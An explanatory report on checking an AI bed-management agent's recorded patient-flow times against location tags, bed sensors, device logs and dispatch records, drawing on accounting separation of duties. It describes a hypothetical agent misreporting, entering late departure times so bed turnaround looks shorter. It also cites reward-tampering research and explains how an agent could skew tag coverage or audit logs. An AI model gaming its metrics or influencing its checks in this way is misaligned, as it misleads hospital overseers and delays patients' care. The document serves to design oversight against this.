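# Independent event capture for hospital patient flow: checking an AI agent's records against location tags, device logs and service records

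## Hospital patient flow and the records that measure it

Patient flow is the movement of patients through a hospital, from arrival through treatment to discharge, together with the turnover of the beds they use. Hospitals manage it using recorded times, such as when a patient arrived, when a doctor decided to admit her, when she left her room, and when the bed was ready for someone else. Managers and regulators use the same times to judge the hospital's performance. AI systems have started to take on parts of this work, and one that assigns beds and updates their statuses may record the times used to judge its own performance. Independent event capture lets the hospital check such a system by recording the same events a second time, through equipment or logs that the system cannot write to, and comparing the two records.

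### One patient and one bed

The electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record system, holds the official times, along with notes, orders and results. Its admission, discharge and transfer entries, called the ADT record, are the official record of where a patient is. Bed-management software adds a live board of the hospital's beds, each with a bed status such as occupied, vacated, being cleaned or ready. The systems exchange messages in a standard format called HL7, so a discharge entry in the EHR can automatically change a bed's status on the board from occupied to vacated.

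The table below follows an invented patient with a broken hip who arrives on a Monday and goes home on Thursday. Each row is a milestone, meaning a patient-flow event whose time the hospital measures. Hospitals divide the work differently, but this division is fairly common.

| Milestone | Time | Who usually enters it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived in emergency department | Mon 09:10 | Registration clerk | EHR |
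| Placed in treatment room | Mon 09:45 | Emergency nurse | EHR |
| Decision to admit | Mon 12:50 | Emergency physician | EHR |
| Inpatient bed requested | Mon 13:05 | Emergency physician | EHR |
| Bed assigned | Mon 15:40 | Bed manager | Bed-management software |
| Left emergency department | Mon 17:00 | Emergency nurse | EHR |
| Arrived in ward bed | Mon 17:15 | Ward nurse or care assistant | ADT record |
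| Discharge ordered | Thu 10:00 | Ward physician | EHR |
| Left room, bed vacated and dirty | Thu 12:20 | Ward nurse or clerk | ADT record, then bed-management software |
| Cleaning started | Thu 13:10 | Cleaner | Bed-management software |
| Bed ready | Thu 13:55 | Cleaner | Bed-management software |

Staff have to stop to enter each of the times in that table, which is hard when they are busy. The California HealthCare Foundation's *Using Tracking Tools to Improve Patient Flow in Hospitals* (2011) describes how Christiana Hospital in Delaware inferred patients' locations from the last status in their charts before it installed location tags. An audit there found that the recorded location was right only 80 percent of the time, because staff put looking after patients ahead of updating the system. The figure is old and comes from a single hospital.

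In *Bed Management System Implementation*, Noonan, Hanlon and colleagues describe bed-management software they built for a private Irish hospital and ran on one ward from November 2020 to February 2021. The hospital's older system recorded the admission but not when the patient reached the bed or left the building. Staff learned by word of mouth that a bed needed cleaning or was ready again. Bed turnaround time could not be calculated from these records because they included neither the start nor the end of the interval.

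The new software moved each bed through six statuses, each with its own trigger. The bed manager's assignment reserved the bed. A scan at the admissions desk showed that the patient was on site, and a care assistant's scan at the bedside marked the bed as occupied. A scan at the ward or reception as the patient left put the bed out of service. Care assistants and housekeepers then used a phone to accept the job of cleaning and dressing the bed, and a last scan made it available. The hospital could therefore split a bed's time into occupied, idle and out of service, which its manager valued as a view of how efficiently the ward was working.

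In practice, the trial recorded 574 patients and 47 moves between beds, but missed about half of the moves. Weekend discharges had no valid exit time, because the receptionist who did the scanning was off duty and the software closed the stay once the bed had gone through renewal. Nurses and student nurses made many of the beds and almost never scanned them. For part of the trial, a researcher stood in for the bed manager and sometimes learned of a move only when a patient turned up in a different bed. The trial covered one ward during a pandemic, with software running on a laptop, so it can't establish a general error rate. But entries could go missing on any ward because staff who don't usually scan did the work, the person who does was off duty, or news of a move came late.

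### What hospitals compute from the times

Three common measures come straight out of the table by subtraction.

- **Length of stay** runs from arrival to departure. The patient spent 7 hours 50 minutes in the emergency department and about 67 hours on the ward.
- **Boarding time** is the time an admitted patient waits in the emergency department for an inpatient bed. From the decision to admit at 12:50 to departure at 17:00 is 250 minutes.
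- **Bed turnaround** runs from the moment a patient leaves a bed to the moment it is ready for the next one. Here it is 95 minutes.

The boarding interval is easy to calculate once its start and end times are known, but those times are hard to establish. *Code Help*, a study of a state rule on emergency department crowding, used the time of the electronic bed request as a proxy for the time of the admission decision. Emergency clinicians placed that request only after the admitting team had verbally accepted the patient, so the boarding interval omitted any time spent reaching that agreement. The study also excluded patients bound for psychiatry, for labor and delivery, or directly for a procedure, because their admission times were known to be unreliable.

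The recorded start of a patient's visit can be later than the actual start. *Identifying the Main Bottlenecks in the Workflow of Saudi Arabian Emergency Departments* needed a separate category for "late registration" because some patients had seen the triage nurse or the doctor before anyone registered them. In *Increasing consultant-level staffing as a proportion of overall physician coverage*, the department took length of stay from its record system without cleaning the data, and the interval ended when a nurse entered a departure time.

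Studies differ on how far to trust that closing entry. *A generic method for evaluating crowding in the emergency department* bases its model on arrival and departure times alone, as the two most reliable times available. But in *Evaluating the transitions in care for children presenting with acute asthma*, missing entries left 8,128 visits with a usable time to the decision about where the child would go next, and only 4,709 with a usable time to departure. Most children who went home or to another hospital had the same recorded time for the decision and the departure. Staff probably filled in both fields at once, since families don't leave the moment a doctor decides to send them home.

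### An official score built from EHR times

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, will soon base a national measure on such entries. It finalized the Emergency Care Access and Timeliness measure (ECAT) in November 2025, and the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2025) welcomed the decision as a step against boarding. According to CMS's *Upcoming Emergency Care Access and Timeliness (ECAT) eCQM*, hospitals may report the measure voluntarily from January 1, 2027 and must report it from January 1, 2028, with the 2028 data affecting payment in 2030. CMS's fact sheet on its proposed 2027 payment rule, *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), lists no change to ECAT. Halleman (2026) reported in *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027* that regulators finalized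 the rule on November 4, and a hospital planning around the ECAT dates should check them against the final text.

ECAT replaces two older measures, which track the median time discharged patients spend in the department and the patients who leave without being seen. Both are "chart-abstracted", which means that someone reads the charts and picks out the data. Software will calculate ECAT from fields in the EHR, which saves a great deal of labor but also removes a reader who might have noticed that a time looked odd.

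An emergency visit counts against the hospital if any one of four things happens, under the criteria that CMS publishes:

1. The patient waits more than 60 minutes for a treatment room or a private treatment area.
2. The patient leaves without an evaluation.
3. The patient boards for more than 240 minutes.
4. The whole emergency stay lasts more than 480 minutes.

For the fourth criterion, CMS defines the end of the stay in a related measure for rural emergency hospitals as the "ED departure timestamp", which is meant to indicate when the patient physically left.

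The patient with the broken hip waited 35 minutes for a room and spent 470 minutes in the department, so she passes on both counts. The visit fails because she boarded for 250 minutes, but that figure depends on which entry marks the decision to admit. HL7 lists four that can: an evaluation that ends in that decision, an order to admit, an order for a bed assignment, and the start of the inpatient admission. A hospital whose system holds only the bed order, at 13:05, gets 235 minutes for the same wait, and the visit passes. The code in HL7's *eCQM QICore Content Implementation Guide* works to the minute, with 241 as the first failing value, so a 15-minute difference between entries can change the result. A reply on a federal issue tracker, ONC's *Emergency Department Benchmarking Alliance Feedback for measure IDCMS1264v1*, shows that CMS knows of the problem and will consider a future update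 that starts the clock at the earliest evidence of an admission decision.

CMS then compares each department with others of similar size, in bands of 20,000 visits a year. The score is a z-score, the number of standard deviations a department is above or below its band's average, and a score above zero is worse than average. A hospital that fails to submit its data loses 2 percentage points from its annual payment update. Poor scores carry no such penalty, but they appear on a public website. In the July proposal, CMS also set out new procedures for validating digital measures, which suggests that it does not intend to rely on the EHR's fields without some checking.

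### What AI systems do with beds so far

A flow agent is an AI system that assigns beds, requests transport and cleaning, or updates patient and bed statuses. Much of the software sold for patient flow only forecasts or recommends, and leaves the action to staff. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) describes one such product, launched in September 2026. One of its models projects capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead. Another estimates each patient's discharge day and updates the estimate hourly as new results and notes come in. The product then suggests actions to charge nurses and unit managers. Kontakt.io, a company that sells location sensors, promotes a similar pairing of sensors with predictive models in a guide covered by *Kontakt.io Releases Guide to Implementing AI in Healthcare Operations* (Pennic, 2026). With these tools, a nurse still makes the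 decision and enters the time.

Other products write to hospital systems directly. Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026), a company announcement from November, describes a scheduling agent that sorts referrals by urgency, matches them to appointment slots and can rework existing schedules to fit in urgent patients. The announcement does not mention bed statuses, but an agent with the same kind of access to the bed board would be a full flow agent. The trade press expects hospitals to move in that direction. Becker's Hospital Review's *What agentic AI actually means for healthcare operations* (2026) describes such agents as "acting across systems". In *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, Tsipursky (2026) thinks hospitals will probably give some of them substantial responsibility and urges hospitals to do so deliberately.

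Write access matters because setting a patient's status prompts staff to act and records a time that somebody will later use as a measurement. At St. Vincent's Hospital in Alabama, according to the California HealthCare Foundation, nurses could set a patient's status to "intent to discharge" before the official order came through, which started the preparations up to four hours sooner.

### Two ways to a better score

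Suppose a hospital judges its flow agent on bed turnaround. A patient leaves at 12:20 and the bed is ready at 13:55, a turnaround of 95 minutes. The agent could cut this to 75 minutes by calling the cleaner sooner, so that the bed is ready at 13:35. It could also report 75 minutes by leaving the cleaning unchanged and falsely recording the departure as 12:40. The hospital's dashboard would show the same improvement either way, but only calling the cleaner sooner gives the next patient a bed earlier.

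The agent can record departures late without intending to deceive anyone. It might wait for confirmation before marking a bed as vacated, or process its updates in batches. If someone then tunes it toward the settings that produce the best turnaround figures, the late entries will remain because they shorten the recorded turnaround. They are also harder to notice than beds marked ready too early, which lead to complaints when patients arrive to find them dirty. A departure entered twenty minutes late inconveniences nobody who would notice the error.

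Honest changes in recording can cause the same confusion. According to the California HealthCare Foundation, Providence Holy Cross Medical Center in California reported a 53 percent fall in bed turnaround time in the three months after it installed tracking software. The installation also gave cleaning staff a touch screen to record changes in bed status as they happened. Some of the fall may therefore come from staff recording changes sooner, and comparing the averages before and after installation is not enough to tell how much.

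People kept the records in all of these hospital studies. The findings show that bed and departure times can be badly wrong when busy staff enter them, but not how often an AI agent would get them wrong, or in which direction. An agent that records its own actions has a conflict of interest however accurate its records are. Accountants deal with this conflict through separation of duties, the rule that whoever performs an action must not also control the record used to check it.

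For a flow agent, that calls for an independent source: a record the agent cannot create, edit, delete, configure or trigger. Independence comes in degrees, and few hospital records meet all five conditions. The hospital then needs reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same event and resolving their differences. If the agent has the patient leaving at 12:40 and another record has her leaving at 12:20, somebody has to find out why. Christiana Hospital once timed its patients with graduate students holding clipboards and stopwatches, which is about as independent as a source can be and far too expensive to run every day. These are the sources that can do the job continuously:

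- **Location tags**, part of a real-time location system (RTLS), log where a patient, a staff member or a piece of equipment is.
- **Bed sensors** register whether someone is lying in the bed.
- **Bedside monitors** show when a patient's vital signs start and stop arriving from a room.
- **Infusion pumps** keep a log of when they were running, and so of when a patient was probably attached.
- **Transport dispatch records** log a patient's move from request to completion.
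- **Cleaning dispatch records** do the same for the bed, though the agent's own request may be what opens the job.

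## Choosing sources the agent cannot write

These sources are useful as checks only to the extent that the flow agent can't influence them. The hospital has to work out how much of each source the agent can influence. The principles for doing this come from computer security and accounting, and are much older than AI agents.

### Two keys and three documents

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is better than one that needs a single key. For example, a bank holds one key to a safe-deposit box and the customer holds the other, so one careless or dishonest person can't open the box alone. Levchenko was still teaching computer security from the paper's original pages in *Principles* (2017).

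Two keys limit who can act, but a hospital also needs to know whether the record of an action is true. David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, from an accounting firm, took up that problem in 1987. Their paper, which Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprint in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, distinguishes two ways for business data to be wrong. The books may fail to balance, which a program can detect, or they may balance and still disagree with what is in the warehouse. A program can't detect the second kind of error from the books alone, and the paper notes that computers "do not normally have direct sensors to monitor the real world".

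Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties, which for them meant dividing the work among several people. When a company buys something, one person authorizes the order, a second records the delivery, and a third records the supplier's invoice. A fourth pays only if the first three steps were done properly. If one employee could do all four, she could order goods from a company that doesn't exist and pay it, and the books would still balance.

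A patient's departure fits this model fairly well. The discharge order is like the purchase order, since it shows what ought to happen. The agent's entry is like the invoice, since it is a claim from the party that benefits. The record from a location tag or bed sensor is like the delivery receipt. An accountant who finds an invoice without a receipt holds the payment and asks questions, and a hospital can likewise question a departure time that no other source supports.

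The hospital's position is harder in some ways. Nobody can go back and observe when a patient left, the way a company can recount its boxes a week later. A hospital also can't keep a bed empty until its records agree, as a company can delay a payment until the documents match, so most of the checking has to happen afterwards. In comments added after the workshop, Clark and Wilson thought separation worked better when the people involved had conflicting motives. A supplier wants to be paid, for example, and a warehouse clerk doesn't want to sign for missing boxes. But in a hospital, the ward, the cleaning department and the agent's vendor may all look better when bed turnaround looks short. However, hospitals now have the direct sensors that computers lacked in 1987.

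Clark and Wilson were mainly concerned with errors and fraud by people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in AI systems that learn to maximize a score. In reward tampering, a system raises its score by interfering with the scoring process instead of doing the task. It might change the formula that computes the score or corrupt the information that the formula uses. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. A flow agent that learned to enter late departure times to improve its bed turnaround figures would be doing the same thing. The paper analyzes such cases with diagrams in which arrows stand for cause and effect. An agent can have an incentive to influence a record only if a chain of arrows runs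 from its actions, through the record, to its score, and even then the incentive may not exist. This is the theoretical case for choosing sources the agent can't write. But an agent that uses the same information as its scorer has some reason to keep that information accurate, and giving the scorer a separate source removes that reason. A hospital that scores its agent on separate location data therefore has to be especially careful to make sure the agent can't alter those data. The theory concerns systems that optimize a score, which may not describe every flow agent, although tuning an agent's settings to improve its figures can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) cites an experiment on language models by Denison and colleagues that found reward tampering in 45 of 32,768 deliberately constructed trials.

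### Five questions for any source

A hospital can look for these chains by asking five questions about each source.

1. Can the agent create an entry?
2. Can it trigger an entry without the event taking place?
3. Can it edit or delete an entry?
4. Can it change the rules that produce the entries, such as how long a tag must be out of a room before the software counts a departure?
5. Can it decide which patients or beds the source covers?

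The wording of the second question matters because a flow agent legitimately causes many entries. For example, the agent requests transport, a porter moves the patient, and the location system records the tag in a new place. Nothing is wrong with that record, because the patient did move.

Coverage is easy to forget because an agent that could choose which patients get tags could raise or lower an average without making a false entry. Mutter (2013), in *Emergency Department Real Time Location System Patient and Equipment Tracking*, compared manual and tag records at the Valley Hospital in New Jersey. For emergency patients who went home after treatment, the average stay was 164 minutes in the manual records and 181 minutes in the tag records. Mutter attributed the difference to the hospital not tagging children, who had the shortest stays. If that is right, leaving out one group raised the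 average by 17 minutes.

The table below gives typical answers to the five questions for an agent that can write to the EHR and request transport and cleaning, but has no administrator access to any other system. Each hospital should check these answers against its own installation.

| Source | Create? | Trigger without the event? | Edit or delete? | Change the rules? | Decide coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
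| Location tags | No | No | No | No | Yes, if EHR entries link tags to patients or unlink them |
| Bed sensors | No | No | No | No | Partly, by choosing the patient's bed |
| Bedside monitors | No | No | No | No | Partly, if monitors take patients' identities from the ADT record |
| Infusion pumps | No | No | No | No | Partly, if the EHR links pumps to patients |
| Transport records | Yes, the request | Yes | Often, by canceling or rescheduling | Sometimes | Yes, by making a request or not |
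| Cleaning records | Yes, the request | Yes | Often, by canceling or rescheduling | Sometimes | Yes, by making a request or not |
| EHR audit log | Yes, whenever it uses the EHR | Yes | Depends on the hospital | Depends on the hospital | Only by choosing what to do in the EHR |

The physical sources do well in every column except the last. A tag sends pings whatever the agent does, but those pings are useful only once the tag is linked to a patient, and that link is often stored in the EHR. Midmark's *Reducing Clicks + Increasing Clarity* (2025) describes the company's location system for hospitals that use Epic, a widely used EHR. When a patient arrives, staff type her tag number into a field in Epic, which then sends her details to the location system. An agent with write access to that field could decide whom the system tracks.

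Transport and cleaning records are weak independent evidence because the agent's own request starts the job. They still have some value, since a porter or cleaner usually enters the later steps, and those entries can be much more independent than the request.

The EHR audit log lists who viewed or changed what and when, but it can't show whether an entry is true. If a patient leaves at 12:20 and the agent enters a departure time of 12:40, the log can show that the agent made the entry at 12:41, but not that the time is wrong. Clark and Wilson distinguish checking the books from checking what is in the warehouse, and the log helps a hospital only with the first kind of check.

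A hospital also cannot assume that its audit log is secure. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) reports a survey of 864 US hospitals, 95 percent of which replied. Of those, 44 percent could delete their audit logs, 33 percent could disable them and 11 percent could edit them. The hospitals said they restricted these powers to people such as system administrators, but one vendor pointed out that any software programmer could delete the log. Only 44 percent of hospitals had logs that recorded how data got into the EHR, so the logs at the others might not distinguish typed entries from automated ones. None of the eight hospitals that the inspectors visited analyzed its logs for fraud. These hospitals mostly checked whether staff had read records they should not have opened.

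Those figures are more than a decade old, and EHR software has changed a lot since then. The certification rules are changing too. The *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) from ONC, the federal office that sets certification criteria for EHR software, would have removed the "Auditable events and tamper-resistance" criterion. ONC has since issued the *HTI-5 Final Rule*, and a hospital should check which criteria that rule removed before treating certification as a guarantee of a tamper-resistant log.

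### When two sources share a cause

Two sources that each pass most of the test may still fail together. Suppose a patient goes home at 12:20 and leaves her tag on the bedside table. The agent enters the discharge at 12:40, and the EHR then sends a message that unlinks the tag and opens a cleaning job. The location record shows the patient in her room until 12:40, and the cleaning record begins at 12:40. Both records agree with the agent's entry, but all three are twenty minutes late. Their agreement isn't evidence that the time is correct, because the agent's entry produced both of the other times.

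The Valley Hospital's system had a link of this kind. Staff were supposed to end the tracking by dropping the tag into a collection box when a patient left, but a discharge message from the EHR ended it if it arrived first. In Mutter's 72-hour test on 53 patients, the box ended the tracking for 40 and the discharge message ended it for the other 13, about a quarter. People made the EHR entries that triggered those messages, but an agent with permission to discharge patients could also stop the location record this way.

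A little arithmetic shows how much a shared cause can cost. Say that each of two sources gives the wrong time for 5 percent of departures. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of departures, or between two and three in every thousand. Now say that a shared cause, such as an early or late discharge message, makes both sources wrong together in 2 percent of departures. To keep each source's total at 5 percent, its separate errors must affect about 3.06 percent of the remaining departures. Both sources are then wrong for

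0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021

of departures, or about 21 in every thousand. Each source is exactly as accurate as before, but they are now both wrong about eight times as often. Worse, when a shared cause is responsible, they will probably give the same wrong time, and a comparison between them will find nothing.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended minimizing whatever several users share and all depend on, a principle they called least common mechanism. They were thinking of programs that share software, where a mistake in the shared part can harm everyone who relies on it. The principle applies equally well to records that share a message, a network or a clock.

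A working group at the 1987 workshop, with Wilson as its reporter, came close to this idea from the accounting side when it discussed weak and strong separation of duties. When two typists key in the same form, the separation is weak because both repeat the same process. It is much stronger when two people reach the same result through different processes. The group left the distinction for further research, but it is useful for choosing sources. A second receiver that picks up the same tag repeats the same process, so it can reveal a faulty receiver but not a tag that a patient left on a table. A bed sensor could reveal the abandoned tag because it would register an empty bed. Before a hospital treats two sources as independent, it should check whether any single entry, device or person could make both wrong.

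### When the location system fills in the EHR

Some hospitals let the location system write its times directly into the official record. In Midmark's system, a patient's move to another unit automatically updates her bed assignment in Epic. When she leaves, the software notifies the cleaning staff and changes the bed status. It can also enter the times of events such as arrival in the operating room. *Patient Tracking Tools* (2024), from the sensor company Kontakt.io, describes a similar system in which a patient's arrival in her room can update the EHR without a nurse documenting it.

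Copying the location system's time into the EHR is often an improvement. Nurses have less to type, and a time that comes from a tag is usually harder for an agent to influence than a time that the agent enters. But the hospital then has only one record of the event, where it used to have two. If it compares the EHR's time with the location system's time, it is comparing a number with its own copy, so the two will nearly always match, even if the tag was on the bedside table instead of on the patient.

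The comparison can still catch later changes. Suppose the location system writes 12:20 into the EHR and the agent then changes it to 12:40. If the location system has kept its own record, the hospital can find the difference. Otherwise, the only trace is in the audit log, provided the log recorded the change and nobody has deleted it. A hospital that uses write-back therefore has to keep the underlying location data, and it needs another source, such as a bed sensor, to find errors in the tag data.

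Vendors may not keep those data for long enough. According to *Patient Tracking Tools*, Kontakt.io stores location data for up to one year, and customers can retrieve them for audits. Under the ECAT measure, a hospital's 2028 data will affect its payment in 2030. By then, the vendor's copy of the January 2028 data would have been gone for about a year, so the hospital would need to have made its own. The vendor's copy isn't completely raw either, because Kontakt.io's equipment processes signals on the device and sends only the results to the cloud, including events such as a patient entering a room. With such a system, the hospital should ask for the least processed data it can get and find out how they have already been processed.

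### When one vendor supplies the agent and the tags

Kontakt.io also sells a flow agent. *Improve Bed Availability and Reduce Unnecessary Days*, an article on its website, describes two products that use the same tags, staff badges and room sensors. Rapid Room Turnover detects when a patient with a discharge order leaves the building and sends for a cleaner, then requests transport for the next patient when cleaning is nearly done. Patient Flow Agent combines location data with EHR data to find delays earlier in a patient's stay, and it can act on them through the EHR and other channels.

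There is a good case for buying them together. In the article's example, a patient leaves at noon, but the EHR doesn't register the discharge until 2 p.m., when her nurse has time to finish the paperwork. A system that detects when she leaves could send the cleaner two hours sooner. The company says its two automatic requests save an average of 90 minutes per discharge.

But a hospital that checked this saving with the same location data would be using the vendor's records to judge the vendor's product. Suppose the patient leaves at 12:20, but the sensors don't register it until 12:40. The software sends for a cleaner at 12:40, and the location data show an immediate response. The figures leave out the twenty minutes the bed had already stood empty. This can happen without any dishonesty, and the hospital can't find the error however carefully it studies the vendor's data, because the missed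 detection that delayed the cleaner also kept the delay out of the records.

The vendor's staff may also be able to adjust both the agent and the rules that turn pings into departure times. Clark and Wilson acknowledge that separation of duty fails if the people involved collude. If one vendor can change both the agent and the rules, a single team could make a mistaken or self-serving change without collusion. This arrangement alone doesn't show misconduct, and the article contains no evidence of any.

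The hospital can use the vendor's tags and check a sample of departures against one source from outside the vendor's system, such as its existing bedside monitors. It can also use the contract to require the vendor to get the hospital's approval before changing the rules for departure times.

### Minimum access arrangements

Whatever sources the hospital picks, the agent should have an account that nobody else uses, with no access to the location server, the stored sensor data or the dispatch software's administrator settings. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with only the permissions it needs for its job. Restricting permissions this way limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to investigate when something goes wrong.

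The interface that copies location times into the EHR needs a different account from the agent's. If they share a general "integration" account, the audit log can't show which of them entered a time. Similarly, if the agent works under a nurse's login, the log can't distinguish its entries from the nurse's. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's survey, only 67 percent of hospitals had logs that identified the original author when one person entered data on behalf of another. Clark and Wilson also noted that a computer can't determine whether two accounts belong to the same person. They proposed requiring two people to register a user, and a hospital could apply that rule to any account its agent will use.

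It is less clear what the agent should be able to read. A flow agent may well need live locations to do its work, but it probably doesn't need the reconciliation results, which would show it which departures the tags had missed.

The location data should go into an append-only store, where software can add entries but can't change or remove them. The location server should write to this store directly, before any data passes through the EHR. Clark and Wilson required a log of this kind, with enough information to reconstruct every operation, and compared it to old account books. Bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries, so an erasure was a sign of fraud. The store should hold every ping the hospital can obtain, with its tag, receiver and time. It should also hold the history of links between tags and patients, including what caused each link to end. Without that history,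 the hospital can't tell a patient who handed in her tag from one whose tracking stopped because of a discharge entry.

The store's location also matters because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a clever attacker can undo a computer's internal record of tampering. The agent's vendor and the team that runs the agent should therefore have no administrator rights over the store.

Somebody outside that team should also own the rules that turn pings into departure times and the policy on which patients get tags. Under one of Clark and Wilson's rules, a person who can certify a procedure may not run it. The owner could be the quality department or internal audit, and would have to approve any change to the rules, even one made by the vendor's engineers. A small hospital may have only one person who knows how to administer all these systems. It can still make the finance department the only administrator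 of the raw store, since keeping a copy safe takes much less expertise than running a location system.

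## Recording movement with location tags

A location tag transmits little more than its ID number. The room and time in the record come from receivers on the walls or ceiling and from software that interprets their signals. If that software records a patient in the wrong room, the hospital may mistake the flow agent's correct entry for an error.

### From a signal to a room

Kamel Boulos and Berry (2012), in *Real-time locating systems (RTLS) in healthcare*, describe the usual parts of these systems. Tags transmit their ID numbers at intervals, and fixed receivers detect them. A program called the location engine works out each tag's position, and other software sends that position to bed boards and hospital records.

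Location engines differ, and vendors often keep theirs private. Choi, Tugume and colleagues (2026), in *A retrospective study of smart spot, a Bluetooth low-energy real-time location system*, published theirs in detail. They ran it in the outpatient department of a Ugandan hospital, where children or their caregivers wore a Bluetooth beacon on a lanyard. It works like this:

1. The beacon broadcasts its number, and a receiver in each room, called a gateway, picks it up.
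2. Once a second, each gateway sends the server a list of the beacons it can detect and the strength of each signal. Strength is in decibels (dB), as a negative number, and a value closer to zero is stronger. A 10 dB drop means a tenth of the power.
3. The server smooths the readings by taking the 75th percentile of the last 20 seconds.
4. It compares the result with a threshold for that room, roughly the strength of a beacon in the doorway. A patient enters a room when her signal there is at least 5 dB above the threshold, and at least 5 dB stronger than in the room where the software last had her. She leaves when it falls more than 10 dB below the threshold. Either way, she must already have spent 30 seconds in her previous location.
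5. The server logs her new location, which is either a room or "Travelling".

The example below applies those rules to the patient with the broken hip, who leaves her room at 12:20 on Thursday. The readings are invented, and both rooms have a threshold of −70 dB.

| Time | Smoothed signal in her room | Smoothed signal next door | Recorded location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:19:30 | −58 dB | −80 dB | Her room |
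| 12:20:10 | −74 dB | −77 dB | Her room |
| 12:20:20 | −83 dB | −73 dB | Travelling |
| 12:20:50 | −91 dB | −88 dB | Travelling |

At 12:20:10 her signal is below the threshold, but not by enough to count as leaving. Ten seconds later it has dropped far enough. The gateway next door detects her as she walks past, but her signal there would have to reach −65 dB to count as entering.

The gap between the two limits prevents the software from repeatedly recording a patient who stands in a doorway as leaving and returning. The smoothing also adds a small delay. If her signal drops sharply, about 15 of the last 20 readings have to be weak before the 75th percentile falls, so the software registers the departure about 15 seconds late. An arrival needs only five or six strong readings. A 15-second delay doesn't matter when the suspected error is 20 minutes, but it shows that the time a tag system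 records depends partly on settings people chose.

Each of the gateway's once-a-second detections is called a ping. A hospital needs to keep the pings, and not only the list of rooms, to test later whether a different threshold would have given a different answer.

### Why a patient can appear next door

Radio signals pass through most interior walls, so the gateway in the next room usually detects the tag too. The software then has to use signal strength to estimate which side of the wall the patient is on, but signal strength depends on distance as well as walls.

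In open space, a radio signal loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Suppose a patient's bed stands against a partition, 6 meters from the gateway in her own room and 1.5 meters from the one next door. The shorter distance makes her tag's signal 12 dB stronger at the gateway next door. If the partition absorbs 3 dB, the difference is still 9 dB, which exceeds the 5 dB margin in the Ugandan rules. If the signal also clears the threshold, the software will record a move to the next room even though she is still in bed. Bodies and furniture also absorb and reflect radio waves, so the software may record her return when she turns over.

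NHS England's *Implementing RTLS for asset tracking and capacity management* describes location errors at Princess Alexandra Hospital in Essex. The hospital's first trial system was accurate only to about 6 meters and could report a device in the wrong room when two adjacent rooms shared a Wi-Fi access point. The clinical and estates teams also used different names for the same rooms, so staff could misread a correct location. The hospital replaced the system with a more accurate one.

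Walls block infrared light, so infrared systems avoid the false moves caused by signals passing through walls. Kamel Boulos and Berry note that an infrared system can lose a patient for a while if bedding covers her badge or the badge flips over. For checking an agent, this is better than recording a false move that looks real, because the lost signal leaves a visible gap in the record.

### Choosing among the technologies

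Passive radio tags (passive RFID) have no battery. A reader's signal powers them long enough to send back their number. Active tags have a battery and transmit on their own. Some active tags use common standards such as Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and others use a manufacturer's own frequency band. Ultra-wideband tags send very short pulses, and the receivers usually work out distance from the pulses' travel time instead of their strength. Walls affect travel time much less than strength, but the timing has to be extremely precise because radio waves cover 30 centimeters in a nanosecond.

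| Technology | How well it identifies the room | Update rate | Tag battery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | Very well while the tag is in view | Usually every few seconds | Yes | High: about $1,440 per room and $38 per tag in one clinic |
| Passive radio | Depends on the number and placement of antennas | Twice a second in one clinic | None | Tags from $0.04 to $1.50, but many readers |
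| Active radio, own band | Often to within 1 to 4 meters, so adjacent rooms are a risk | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Varies by vendor |
| Bluetooth | Room level at best with one gateway per room | Every 1 to 20 seconds in two hospitals | Yes, small | Low |
| Wi-Fi | Poorly, to within 5 to 10 meters | Every 5 minutes in one hospital | Yes, larger | Low if the network is already dense enough |
| Ultra-wideband | Well, often to within a meter | Can be several times a second | Yes | High to install |

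Products can combine technologies from different rows of the table. *A comparison of commercial and custom-made electronic tracking systems* (Vakili, Pandit and colleagues, 2015) describes a commercial system, tested at a Johns Hopkins eye clinic, that used infrared to identify the room and radio to send the result. According to NHS England, hospitals can add ultra-wideband to an existing Wi-Fi or Bluetooth system to improve its accuracy. Some newer access points have many directional Bluetooth antennas, which NHS England says can be used to find a tag's direction instead of relying on signal strength alone. The Wi-Fi accuracy in the table also comes from NHS England, which ranks Wi-Fi as the least accurate of the methods it covers.

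The range for active tags comes from a systematic review, *Real-Time Person Identification in a Hospital Setting*. Results varied widely among the systems it covers, and the lowest reported accuracy was 52.4 percent. In one study, adding a second antenna in the same room increased accuracy by 10 percent. In another, a detector could read a tag on a card from 80 centimeters away, but had to be within 5 centimeters to read one in a wristband. A system that can detect staff badges may therefore fail to detect patients' wristbands.

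Published costs are hard to compare. Musser, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring impact of a quality improvement initiative on glaucoma clinic flow*, paid $31,728 for a passive system covering 23 spaces at the University of Michigan. That is about $1,380 per space, only slightly less than the infrared system's $1,440 per room, but Newman-Casey, Musser and colleagues (2020) put the same Michigan system's cost at about a tenth of commercial alternatives. Students volunteered much of the labor. The tags cost almost nothing, but covering a large area takes a lot of equipment. The emergency department in Geers and colleagues (2020), *Characterization of emergency department abandonment using a real-time location system*, had 734 antennas, or one for every 74 square feet.

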